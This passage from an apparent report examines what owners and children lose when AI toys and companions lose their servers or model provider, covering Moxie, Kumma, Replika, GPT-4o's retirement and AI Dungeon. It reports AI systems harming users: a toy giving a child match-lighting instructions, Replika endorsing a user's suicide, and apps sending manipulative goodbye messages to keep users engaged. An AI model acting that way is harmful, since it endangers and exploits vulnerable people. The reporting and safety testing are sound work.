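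Owners who had chosen Mistral may have noticed nothing, because their bears would have lost only the option to use OpenAI's language model. But if FoloToy's hosted service also relied on OpenAI for speech recognition, no bear could have processed spoken questions. An owner whose bear went silent on the default setting could perhaps have got it working again by selecting Mistral, but would first have had to guess what was wrong.

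These families also faced a risk if their bears kept working. For at least part of the audit, those bears may have been running with the safeguards PIRG had just shown to be inadequate. A child whose bear used Mistral might still have been able to get instructions for lighting a match after FoloToy had decided the same bear was not fit to sell. FoloToy did not publicly advise parents to switch the toy off in the meantime.

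The fix probably reached existing owners automatically, because FoloToy deployed its new rules through the cloud. A bear bought in October should have received the same protection as one bought in December. Its owner would not have needed to install anything, and might never have learned that the toy had been unsafe.

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked for more, calling on Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys, warn families who already had them and offer refunds. Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, supports direct warnings and points out that the marketplaces have electronic records of who bought what. FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, so it presumably had contact details for many buyers.

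## What stops working when the servers behind a device go away

No Kumma owner has publicly described a bear going silent, so the best evidence of what households lose comes from devices that stopped working for reasons other than a language model provider cutting off the maker. Usually the maker ran out of money or a parent company shut down the product. In one case, Works with Nest, Google withdrew access that other companies' products relied on.

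### Moxie's closing notice

Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face, built by the start-up Embodied for children aged five to ten. It played Simon Says, told jokes and held open-ended conversations. It launched in 2020 at $1,499, including a year's subscription, according to The Robot Report. Fortune (2022) reported a price of $1,000 plus a recurring $39 fee, and by 2024 Embodied was charging $799.

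Moxie analysed camera images on board and sent only the resulting data to Embodied, according to Mozilla's privacy review *Moxie Robot* (2023). Conversation depended on other companies. Google transcribed the child's speech, and Embodied's own language software then tried to answer. If it couldn't, Embodied sent part of the transcript to OpenAI and filtered the reply before Moxie spoke it.

In early December 2024 Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. It could no longer pay for the servers, according to the MIT Technology Review story that Rowlands (2026) excerpts in *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* Embodied itself switched Moxie off, and nothing suggests that Google or OpenAI had withdrawn anything.

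Embodied told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the service would probably end "within days". None of the Moxie robot's interactive or learning functions would work offline. Owners would also lose the parents' app and guides, warranties, repairs and customer support. The company included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, many of whom had grown attached to the robot.

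Embodied said it could not afford refunds. If somebody bought the company or its assets, it said, it would try to prioritize people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some as a Christmas present. It referred owners with payment plans to their lenders, so a family could still owe money on a robot that no longer spoke. Embodied also pointed out that its terms let it end the service at any time without notice, and called the announcement a courtesy.

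In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said some parents had offered to pay subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered. Others suggested buying the company or publishing its technology.

The servers lasted longer than Embodied had predicted. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported the closure on 10 December, and the company set 30 January 2025 as the final date for its cloud service. Former employees used those seven weeks to write a replacement.

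### OpenMoxie

Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce Moxie's cloud services locally. About two weeks later, Pirjanian announced that former engineers were writing OpenMoxie, a server that owners could run on their own computers. In the announcement, quoted by OSnews, he promised "basic functionality" and suggested that "technically inclined individuals" could run the server for owners who couldn't. Embodied released OpenMoxie on 17 January, 13 days before the deadline.

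Moxie first needed an update, version 24.10.803, to connect to a server in the home instead of Embodied's. The company's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to switch the robot on, connect it to Wi-Fi, wait up to an hour and restart it. This was easy for a family that read the message in time and had a working robot.

Other owners had more trouble. In *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a forum thread started by an owner called Chris, one person's update reached 10% and dropped back to zero, another's robot would not join the Wi-Fi, and a third had moved house and missed the deadline. Chris thought a Moxie nobody had ever switched on wouldn't work with OpenMoxie, because it would not have downloaded the update.

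The deadline may have been less strict than Embodied announced. Chris later told the owner who had moved that a robot used at any time until about late February 2025 had probably received the update. But buyers of second-hand robots still had to check for the update. A guide on the same forum, *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*, warns that a Moxie without it "might be a brick".

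Installing the server takes some technical confidence. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, requires a computer on the same network as the robot, an OpenAI account with credit, and Docker, a free program that runs packaged server software. The computer can be a cheap single-board model such as a Raspberry Pi 5. The owner types two commands into a terminal window and finishes the setup on a web page.

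Setting up OpenMoxie is a short job for someone used to running servers, but Chris, in *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, needed 20 steps and reinstalled Docker several times. Moxie connected only after Chris replaced the computer's name with its network address. When that address changed, Moxie stopped connecting until Chris found the right setting and entered the new one. The computer also has to be on whenever somebody wants to talk to Moxie, so a parent has to keep a small server running.

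OpenMoxie restored only part of the product. Owners got back Daily Missions, Reading and Wild Workout, but not Ocean Explorer, Animal Faces or Story Maker. Chris missed the animated animal masks and called the result a "bare bones version of Moxie". Chris was also too late to carry over saved progress, which required a recovery key and had to be done while Embodied's servers were still working. But OpenMoxie also let owners remove activities their child disliked, write their own conversations or leave the robot in a mode where it only chatted.

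Although owners host OpenMoxie themselves, the robot still depends on a model provider. OpenMoxie calls OpenAI to transcribe speech and again to compose replies, and the owner now pays for these services, which Embodied could no longer afford. The owner also bears the risk of a cutoff, because OpenAI could suspend the owner's account or retire a model the software needs. If OpenMoxie still uses whisper-1 when OpenAI shuts that speech model down in February 2027, it will be unable to transcribe what a child says until someone changes the code. Embodied disclaimed any duty to maintain the software and made owners responsible for complying with other companies' agreements.

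Moxie's main safeguard for children, KidFilter, probably did not survive. Embodied had advertised that it filtered out inappropriate topics and responses. Velasco's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes it as cloud-based software that checked each conversation. The OpenMoxie instructions don't mention KidFilter, and they list no separate filter among the project's components, which include a "simple" chat service that sends prompts to OpenAI.

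If KidFilter is gone, a child using OpenMoxie relies on the wording of the prompt and on OpenAI's training. PIRG's conversations with Kumma show how badly a toy running on an OpenAI model can behave when the maker's filter is weak. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of OpenMoxie. Since the code is public, a parent who can program could add a filter, but most parents would have to trust the version they downloaded.

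Neither Embodied nor the volunteers appear to have published how many owners got OpenMoxie running. The number can't be estimated from the forum either, because people go there for help with problems, and owners who gave up when they saw that setup involved Docker may never have posted.

### Moxie under a new company

Moxie later returned as a commercial product. Kush Taneja started Moxie Robots, Inc. in 2025, according to the company's *About Us* page. The company acquired the rights to Moxie and began reactivating old robots in stages. Owners install an app, verify that they are adults and wait for an activation code.

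Moxie Robots can restore some robots that OpenMoxie could not. It accepts any unit with software from September 2022 or later and estimates that about 5% have older software. Most families who missed the January 2025 update should be able to get their robot talking again. The company tells the rest to open the robot and install new software by hand, or to buy another robot for $499.

Reactivation costs $39 a month or $348 a year. A family that paid $799 for a robot in 2024 would spend another $696 on two years of service at the annual rate. Moxie Robots acknowledges that owners have already paid a significant amount, but says it received none of that money, and it accepts no liability for Embodied's promises.

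When a Moxie robot comes back into service, it "will NOT remember your child", because the new company did not receive Embodied's customer data. This protects the family's privacy, but the child has to introduce herself again to a robot she may have talked to for years. Many also have ageing batteries that owners can't replace, and the company suggests leaving the robots plugged in.

The revived Moxie still depends on the cloud, so its buyers rely on a small company's servers, as Embodied's customers did. A child can also talk to the same character on a phone or tablet without owning a robot, which shows how little of the product is in the hardware.

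### Revolv, Jibo and the Humane AI Pin

Other closures left owners with different amounts of warning, money and working hardware.

| Device and who closed it | Price | Notice | What stopped | Refund | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub, 2016: Nest, its parent company | $299 | About three months, on Revolv's website | The hub and its app | Offered after complaints | None from Nest |
| Jibo, 2019: the company's successors after it failed | $899 | A spoken message in March that gave no date | Most online functions | No general offer | NTT bought the technology, mainly for healthcare and education |
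| Moxie, 2025: Embodied | $799 by the end | "Within days"; about seven weeks in practice | All interactive functions | None | OpenMoxie, then a paid relaunch |
| Humane AI Pin, 2025: Humane | $699, later $499, plus $24 a month | 10 days | Voice, calls and AI answers | Only for recent purchases | Software by hobbyists |

The Revolv hub let people control lights, locks and other household devices from different brands in one app. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought the hub's maker in 2014, stopped selling the hub and switched off its service on 15 May 2016. The lights and locks still worked, but owners needed another hub to control them together. Nest had a wealthy parent and could easily have kept the servers running for longer. It offered compensation after owners complained publicly, and the US Federal Trade Commission looked into the closure.

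Jibo was a tabletop robot that turned towards people and danced. Its maker ran out of money and sold its assets to an investment firm in 2018. In March 2019, the robots played owners a farewell message saying that the servers would soon shut down. Owners had no obvious company to complain to, because the one that had sold the robot was no longer operating.

The Humane AI Pin was a badge-sized assistant that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. Even before the service closed, sales were reportedly only in the low tens of thousands and returns were rising, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that HP was buying much of the company, including its software and patents but not the Pin, for $116 million. Humane switched off the service ten days later and limited refunds to Pins shipped since 15 November.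 Earlier buyers got no refund and were left with a device that could do little more than report its battery level.

Unlike Moxie's closure, Humane's involved a large payment, but most owners still got nothing. When Amazon dropped the business version of Astro, a wheeled patrol robot, in 2024, it refunded the $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit, Popular Science reports. Amazon could afford to do this and wanted to keep its customers. Humane was leaving the business, so it had little commercial reason to please its customers.

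### Works with Nest

Works with Nest was closer to a provider's cutoff, because Google withdrew an API that other companies had built into their products. The programme had let a Philips Hue lamp turn off when a Nest thermostat detected that everyone had gone out, or flash when a Nest alarm detected smoke.

In May 2019 Google announced it would close the programme on 31 August. It was moving customers to a system built around Google Assistant and wanted tighter control over what data other companies received. It did not accuse the lamp makers of breaking its rules, and they could do little to prevent the closure.

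Owners and partners objected, and within about ten days Google softened the plan. People who kept their old Nest accounts could keep using their existing connections, but nobody could add new ones after August. Some owners had expected to lose their connections that summer but kept them for four more years, until Google switched off the remaining ones in September 2023.

These owners lost little compared with Moxie's owners. Their lamps still lit and their thermostats still controlled the heating, but the devices were no longer linked. A toy that rents its only language model from a provider depends much more on a single connection. Google's compromise of letting existing devices continue would also be harder to justify after a safety suspension. It makes sense when nothing is wrong with the devices, but it would have left the Kumma bears already in homes on the same model that had just failed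 PIRG's tests.

### The Argus II retinal implant

Owners with devices implanted in their bodies had the most to lose. The Argus II, made by the US company Second Sight, gave limited vision to people blinded by an inherited retinal disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor worn on the body, which transmitted signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Patients saw patterns of light that helped them make out a doorway or the edge of a pavement. The system cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and more than 350 people received one.

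Second Sight stopped making the Argus II implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020 as it ran short of money. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris published an investigation in the magazine IEEE Spectrum into what happened to the patients. The implants didn't need a remote server, so they kept working until something broke, but then patients had no reliable source of spare parts or repairs. One patient whose doctors wanted an MRI scan had trouble getting the information he needed about the implant from Second Sight.

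Owners of the Argus II therefore lost support rather than servers. Even a device that needs no server can become unusable if the only company that understands it stops supporting it. People can also lose a device that still works. Popular Science describes a woman with epilepsy whose experimental brain implant had reportedly reduced her seizures from three a month to none. Surgeons removed it after its maker ran out of funding.

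Losing one's sight is far more serious than having a toy go silent, but the implants clearly show the harm of having no alternative. A Revolv owner could buy another hub that week, while an Argus II patient could not get the same implant from another supplier.

### What decides how much an owner loses

When the servers go away, an owner keeps at least the functions that work offline. Moxie could move, display expressions and analyse images by itself, but its owners kept nothing of use because Embodied had designed every activity to need the cloud. Two activities, Reading and Wild Workout, later worked on a home server, which suggests that the company could have made more of the robot independent from the start. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) studied 72 people's views on whether Moxie's service should continue. Participants argued that developers should make robots less dependent on their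 companies, and one suggested a final software release that would preserve basic functions indefinitely.

This matters just as much when a provider cuts off a maker that is still in business, because the device has whatever offline functions the maker built into it, no matter who caused the interruption.

What owners lose can also depend heavily on which provider withdraws. If OpenAI had cut off Embodied in late 2023, Moxie would probably have kept its scheduled activities and the answers that Embodied's own software could produce, since Mozilla found that OpenAI supplied only the rest. If Google had withdrawn speech recognition, the robot could still have talked but would not have understood the child.

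Advance notice gives owners time to act. Moxie's owners had about seven weeks, although Embodied had led them to expect a few days, and many used the time to install the update. Humane gave owners ten days. If a model provider gives any warning, it warns the maker, which may prefer not to tell owners until it knows whether it will regain access.

But owners need to do less in that time if a provider has cut off the maker. Moxie needed new software because its server was shutting down and the robot had to connect to another. A device like Kumma would still connect to the maker's server after a provider's cutoff, so a family that has moved house or left the toy in a cupboard for three months should find it working, provided the maker has switched models by then. If a device does need an update, the maker can keep offering it, with no date after which an unopened robot can no longer be made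 to work.

In *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Aaron blames Embodied for planning a rescue only after owners protested. A solvent maker that also starts late has a better chance of recovering. It still employs people who understand the product, and it can keep its safety filter and its record of a child's earlier conversations while it changes models. OpenMoxie's volunteers had to rebuild the service without Embodied's cloud, and Taneja's company had to start without its customers' data.

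Refunds are the hardest part to predict. Embodied could not afford them, while Nest and Amazon could. Humane's sale brought in $116 million, but its earlier customers got nothing, so a company needs a duty or a reason to pay as well as the money. A maker that has lost its provider can still refund customers if it has enough cash. The model provider usually has far more money than the maker, but it sold nothing to the owner.

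The cutoff may use up the maker's money. FoloToy stopped selling all its products while it audited its toys, and a company with less cash might not have survived a longer pause. If such a company had failed, the people who owned its toys would have lost the server as well as the model.

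## What people lose when a companion goes silent

In September 2021 OpenAI began to cut off Project December, a website where people exchanged text messages with artificial characters. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, had built it on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The site involved no toy or robot, but it is the closest well-documented case to a companion device whose maker loses its provider, because people went there to talk to a particular character.

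Users bought credits to talk to one of Rohrer's characters, such as the friendly Samantha, or to one they described themselves. Joshua Barbeau described his fiancée Jessica, who had died in 2012, and talked to the simulation. The San Francisco Chronicle published his story in July 2021. The service became so popular that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could make the characters racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021).

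OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the project or close it. In an interview with CodeNewbie before the cutoff, Rohrer said the company wanted him to monitor and record users' conversations and to flag some of them. He refused, calling this a gross violation of privacy. He also dismissed OpenAI's worry that a character might tell somebody how to vote or encourage a depressed user to commit suicide. He thought adults could decide for themselves what to discuss with a machine.

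The worry about suicide was reasonable, and OpenAI had good reason to want some check on the conversations, though that would have meant less privacy for users. Linnea Laestadius, who researches public health policy, and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021 by users of Replika, a companion app. One user had asked Replika whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and it replied "it would, yes", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*

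After Rohrer refused, users lost access to GPT-3, but the service continued. Samantha ran on weaker models until Rohrer eventually shut the character down himself. The weaker models probably included GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI that he had already connected to the site.

Nobody seems to have surveyed Project December's users about the change. They may have been better prepared than most, because every character expired once it had used up its credits, and users could talk to it about its approaching end. Nieman Storyboard reports that Barbeau had also saved his conversations as image files with the site's export function. A child with a talking bear usually has no such preparation and no transcript to keep.

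### Losing a relationship

Most research on companion loss is about apps that their own operators closed or changed. It shows how people react when a companion disappears, but it is only indirect evidence of how a provider's cutoff affects them.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023 with about a week's notice. In the days before and after the shutdown, Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions about the loss and how they were coping. Most described a complicated experience, both emotional and technological, and spoke of it as a death, literally or metaphorically. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

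These users knew they had been talking to software. Banks told Scientific American they felt that even if the companion wasn't real, their feelings about the connection were. A few people were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Banks recruited volunteers from an online forum, so the most attached users were probably the most likely to reply. She also questioned them only around the time of the closure, so her study can't show how long the grief lasted.

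In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider pattern by compiling 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform altered or ended people's companions. For 19 of these cases, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each post and comment for signs of distress, then compared the trends with those in three unrelated forums.

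In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect. The odds rose by about 6% for stress and 11% for suicidal expression, though the last estimate was less certain. Stress then eased by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, it would return to its earlier course after roughly two weeks, when the study's observation period ended.

Loneliness rose more when the change removed something people relied on to maintain the relationship. It also rose more when the platform offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an older version. The odds of a post expressing loneliness were initially about 49% higher when the platform offered no such help than when it did, although the difference shrank over the following days.

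These percentages describe what people wrote in public, so an 11% rise in suicidal expression doesn't mean that 11% more people became suicidal. Do and colleagues generally included only changes that users had visibly objected to or that took the companion away altogether, so quieter changes may cause less distress. Their list includes a provider's cutoff of the companion service Janitor AI, but the averages don't show how its users reacted.

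A cutoff may also make the loss harder to understand than an app's closure would, because while the maker looks for another model, owners don't know when or whether the toy will speak again. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of research on these endings, describes how such uncertainty can lead to "ambiguous loss", in which people keep trying to recover a companion that may not return.

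### Losing a familiar personality

A companion can seem gone even when it still talks. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children might see sexual content. Replika's maker responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

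*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data ended in late February. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). Since people post more when they are upset, the change in percentage is a better guide than the change in count. In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

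The researchers also ran experiments, because Reddit posts alone couldn't establish what had caused the distress. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn. If users couldn't return to the old version, the average was 8 when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it became cold. The average for a cold companion fell to 39 if they could return.

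A maker can't offer that choice after a provider cuts it off, because it no longer has the old model. Even a better model could disappoint owners. In another experiment, one group of users imagined no change and another imagined a companion that understood language better. Mourning averaged 14 in the first group and 21 in the second. The difference is small and the update was imagined, but the result suggests that owners don't judge a replacement by its abilities alone.

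When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though many users found the older model warmer. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI was changing its own product, so no separate maker was involved. But users kept the same app and got a different model, much as a toy's owner would keep the same toy with a different model if its maker switched providers.

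Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first protest. In 402 (27%) of them, people expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar. Others missed it as a tool for their work or objected to losing the choice. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, one Japanese user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and said they had cried all morning.

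The #keep4o campaign continued for months. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Users wanted to keep the model partly because of what had developed through long use, and many doubted that its successor was an adequate replacement. The posts can't show whether any one person was still grieving in March.

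Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed several generations of OpenAI's models and attributed the difference to something other than empathy. If that is right, a maker could choose a replacement that scores just as well on empathy and still upset the device's owners, who are used to the old model's manner.

### Losing memories and routines

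Stored memories are easier to save than a personality. A language model doesn't store earlier conversations by itself. As Rohrer explained to CodeNewbie, his software sent the previous dialogue back to GPT-3 with every new message. GPT-3 could accept only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation the software dropped the oldest part, and the character forgot the user's name.

A toy maker that keeps the child's history on its own server can send it to the next model, though a model that accepts less text can use less of it. Owners are more likely to lose that history when the maker itself closes, as Moxie's maker did, or when the provider stores the only copy.

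People value these records for more than nostalgia. Do and colleagues report that when the app Chai tested limiting visible chat history to the latest 14 days, users objected, saying they went back to older conversations to resume them. By contrast, when Inflection turned to business customers, it let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations. An export preserves what was said, but a family would still need a device that could use it.

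Routines depend on the device working at the right moment. Moxie led children through drawing, storytelling and mindfulness activities and was meant to help them regulate their emotions, according to Fortune. A child who did a calming exercise with the robot every evening would lose the exercise as well as the character. A three-day interruption could matter to that child, while someone who used the robot once a month might not notice. The studies of Soulmate, Replika and GPT-4o didn't measure this kind of loss.

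### Could losing a companion be good for people?

Some people would argue that dependence on a machine is the real harm, so ending it helps. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology, and researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, have warned that children may form attachments to AI companions that weaken their relationships with people. On this view, a child's grief over a toy that has gone silent shows that the toy should never have been sold.

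*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people may also have relied more on companions as their lives got worse. Almost two thirds of the users didn't answer the second survey, although the researchers corrected for this statistically.

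Commercial design also creates some of the attachment. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by De Freitas and others which found that many companion apps use emotionally manipulative replies when users try to say goodbye. These replies sometimes increased users' activity after the goodbye by as much as 14-fold. If an app makes leaving difficult, a user's distress at losing it is poor evidence that the app was good for them.

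The best evidence that stopping can help comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. They saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered the follow-up.

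But this was very different from losing a companion. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. They had agreed to stop, knew when they could start again and were paid. Anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week couldn't take part, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The experiment found no significant improvement in people's emotional state or general well-being.

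Companions may help some people too. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, has been running a trial in which people who had never used a companion app try one for three weeks, while others play word puzzles. Scientific American reported in 2025 that her early results ranged from neutral to quite positive. Three weeks is too short to rule out harms that might appear over a year.

Heavy use may harm some people, and suddenly losing the companion may harm them again. Do and colleagues studied the first two weeks after a disruption, while *Living with AI Companions* compared people a year apart, so their results don't conflict. A person could be distressed in the first week and better off a year later. No study appears to have followed people long enough after they lost a companion to find out whether this happens.

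Even if ending the dependence is the right aim, a cutoff is a poor way to achieve it. It affects everyone on the maker's account at once, including people who were using the product sensibly. It may not end the dependence either, because if the maker finds another model, the child goes back to the same bear. Adults can find substitutes by themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some GPT-4o users started building their own versions before it was retired.

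*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending these relationships is often essential, but that companies cause harm when they do it abruptly and without support. It cites Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors as one example of a necessary step that still distressed users.

Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone. Alibaba's Qwen removed its companions that day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. No one seems to have published a comparison of the two groups of users, which could show whether the extra time helped.

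The loss some children will feel doesn't justify leaving a dangerous toy running. The provider can justify withdrawing the model by the danger this prevents, but it has much less evidence that the sudden silence is itself good for the child.

### Children, isolated adults and people who need an aid

The evidence on children is the weakest, although they are the main users of talking toys. Do and colleagues found no reliable difference for cases affecting vulnerable groups, but they had few such cases, and young children don't post on Reddit. For Moxie, the evidence is mostly testimony. Parents had to explain to their children that the robot was dead, as Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* put it, and some offered to pay much higher fees to keep it. These offers show how much those parents valued Moxie, but not how its loss affected the children.

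A case study by Cagiltay and colleagues examined Embodied's public statements and people's online reactions to the closure. It found that the company had left parents to handle the technical problems and their children's feelings. The researchers didn't test the children or follow them afterwards, so it is unknown whether the sadness usually lasted days or months. After a provider's cutoff, parents also wouldn't know whether to tell a child that the toy was gone or just temporarily broken.

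Isolated adults may have fewer people to help them through the loss. Fortune quoted a letter to Embodied in which a 30-year-old with depression and no friends wrote that "Moxie keeps me going". A company has good reason to share a letter like that, so it is weak evidence about typical customers, but it does show that such customers exist. Many of the Soulmate users who spoke to Banks had experienced loss or isolation, or identified as autistic.

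People may find it hard to talk about their grief. Prothom Alo's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes a Replika user named Butterworth who, after the app's update, wondered how to tell anyone he was grieving for a chatbot. While looking for answers online, he met a woman who was mourning hers, and they began exchanging messages. The loss led him to another person, much as giving up ChatGPT did for some of Zhao's participants. But he met her by chance, and an adult who doesn't look for help may just be lonelier.

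People who use a device as an aid mainly need something that does the same job. An autistic child who practises conversation with a robot might be able to continue with a different one, if it offers suitable exercises as well as talk and the change isn't too upsetting. But the distinction between an aid and a companion isn't always clear. In Lai's study, 93 posts expressed both practical dependence on GPT-4o and attachment to it. A new model that did the same job might still not feel like the one those users had lost.

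## Where a cut-off maker goes next

After a suspension, the maker still has its designs, its server and its unsold toys. It lacks only an AI model to generate the toys' replies, and many companies sell access to one. Where the maker gets its next model largely determines whether owners keep a working toy and whether that toy is any safer.

### Routes back to a model

The smallest change a maker can make is to open another account with the same provider. The toy gets the same model, so it will behave as before unless the maker has also fixed its own filters. This defeats the purpose of the suspension, and a provider that notices can close the second account too.

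A maker can also buy access through a reseller, which has its own arrangement with the provider and passes on its customers' requests. Large cloud companies do this openly, with the provider's consent. The model is again the same, though the reseller may add filters. To stop one toy, the provider needs the reseller's help or has to cut off the reseller, along with customers who have done nothing wrong.

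A cut-off maker can switch to a rival provider, which supplies a different model under different rules. FoloToy reportedly did this when it moved Kumma to Coze. The maker's engineers have little to change, and the new provider has no obligation to ask why the old one cut the maker off.

The last route is an open-weight model, which the maker runs on its own computers or on rented ones. Project December fell back partly on such a model. Nobody can withdraw it, although a company that rents out computers could still refuse the maker as a customer. The maker also no longer has a provider that sees the conversations and can demand a better filter when it notices a problem.

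### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026 R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of PIRG published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. They had signed up as developers with five providers to see what each would ask. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

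The researchers then built a chatbot that played a child's teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's question didn't stop them from building the bear, and may not have been meant to, since Anthropic lets organisations make products for minors if they add safeguards. But NBC News found that some applicants never saw the safeguard requirements, depending on how they had described themselves.

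PIRG's bears had no customers, so the test shows how easily a developer can get an account but not how long the maker of a real toy would keep one. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect uses that harm minors, and these could catch a toy after it goes on sale. But at sign-up, four of the five providers would have given a suspended toy maker no occasion to mention its record.

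Providers have good reason to ask makers whether their products are for children, even though a dishonest maker can lie. They can use honest answers to decide which products to watch, and they have a clear reason to close a maker's account if it lied. Cross told Landymore that if she were an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Park (2026), in a letter for PIRG that cites the report, objects to AI companies leaving child safety to businesses "we know nothing about".

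PIRG also found more than 20 toys on sale online that were advertised as using OpenAI's systems, and five advertised as using Google's, which Google's terms forbid. Some advertisements misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed that one toy used both companies' systems, NBC News reports, so they are poor evidence of which model a toy uses. The stated ages can be unreliable too. In November 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups found Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice. A provider that relied on such settings to find children's products would miss these toys.

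### OpenAI's search for Alilo

A provider that knows a toy's name may still be unable to find the account behind it. Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on an OpenAI model. After PIRG published its first test of the rabbit, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was using the API, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

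The lack of activity from Alilo's domain is weak evidence about which model its toy used. A toy's requests usually come from a rented server and carry the API key of whoever opened the account, who could be a contractor or a reseller. Alilo may also have used a cheaper model and advertised a famous one. Alilo didn't answer Ars Technica's questions, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced what its investigation found.

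This weakens the comparison between Alilo and FoloToy as evidence that suspensions work. OpenAI may have left Alilo alone because Alilo had no account to suspend, or because the toy didn't use an OpenAI model. In either case, the two companies weren't in similar situations.

OpenAI could investigate such a toy fairly cheaply by buying one, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching its own traffic for that sentence. The search would work only if OpenAI kept the relevant requests and had permission to look through them. A match might lead to a reseller that served hundreds of other products, but it would still be better evidence than a domain name.

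### AI Dungeon

The fullest account of a company changing providers after a content dispute concerns AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the Utah start-up Latitude. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off and later explained what it had done to avoid that. As far as is known, OpenAI never cut Latitude off, and the game's players had no device to lose.

The game began in December 2019 on an older OpenAI model and gained access to GPT-3 the following July. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were typing words that made the game generate sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

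Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters or write its own in a very short time, according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. Latitude thought OpenAI's filters were too strict for an adventure game, so it rushed out its own, which worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, the software banned some people by mistake, and staff read private stories until August.

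Some of those players had not asked for anything objectionable. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model. But Latitude says OpenAI's underlying model also contained such material, so the game kept producing scenes for which players were then banned. OpenAI was right to insist that this stop, though by Latitude's account its own model was part of the cause.

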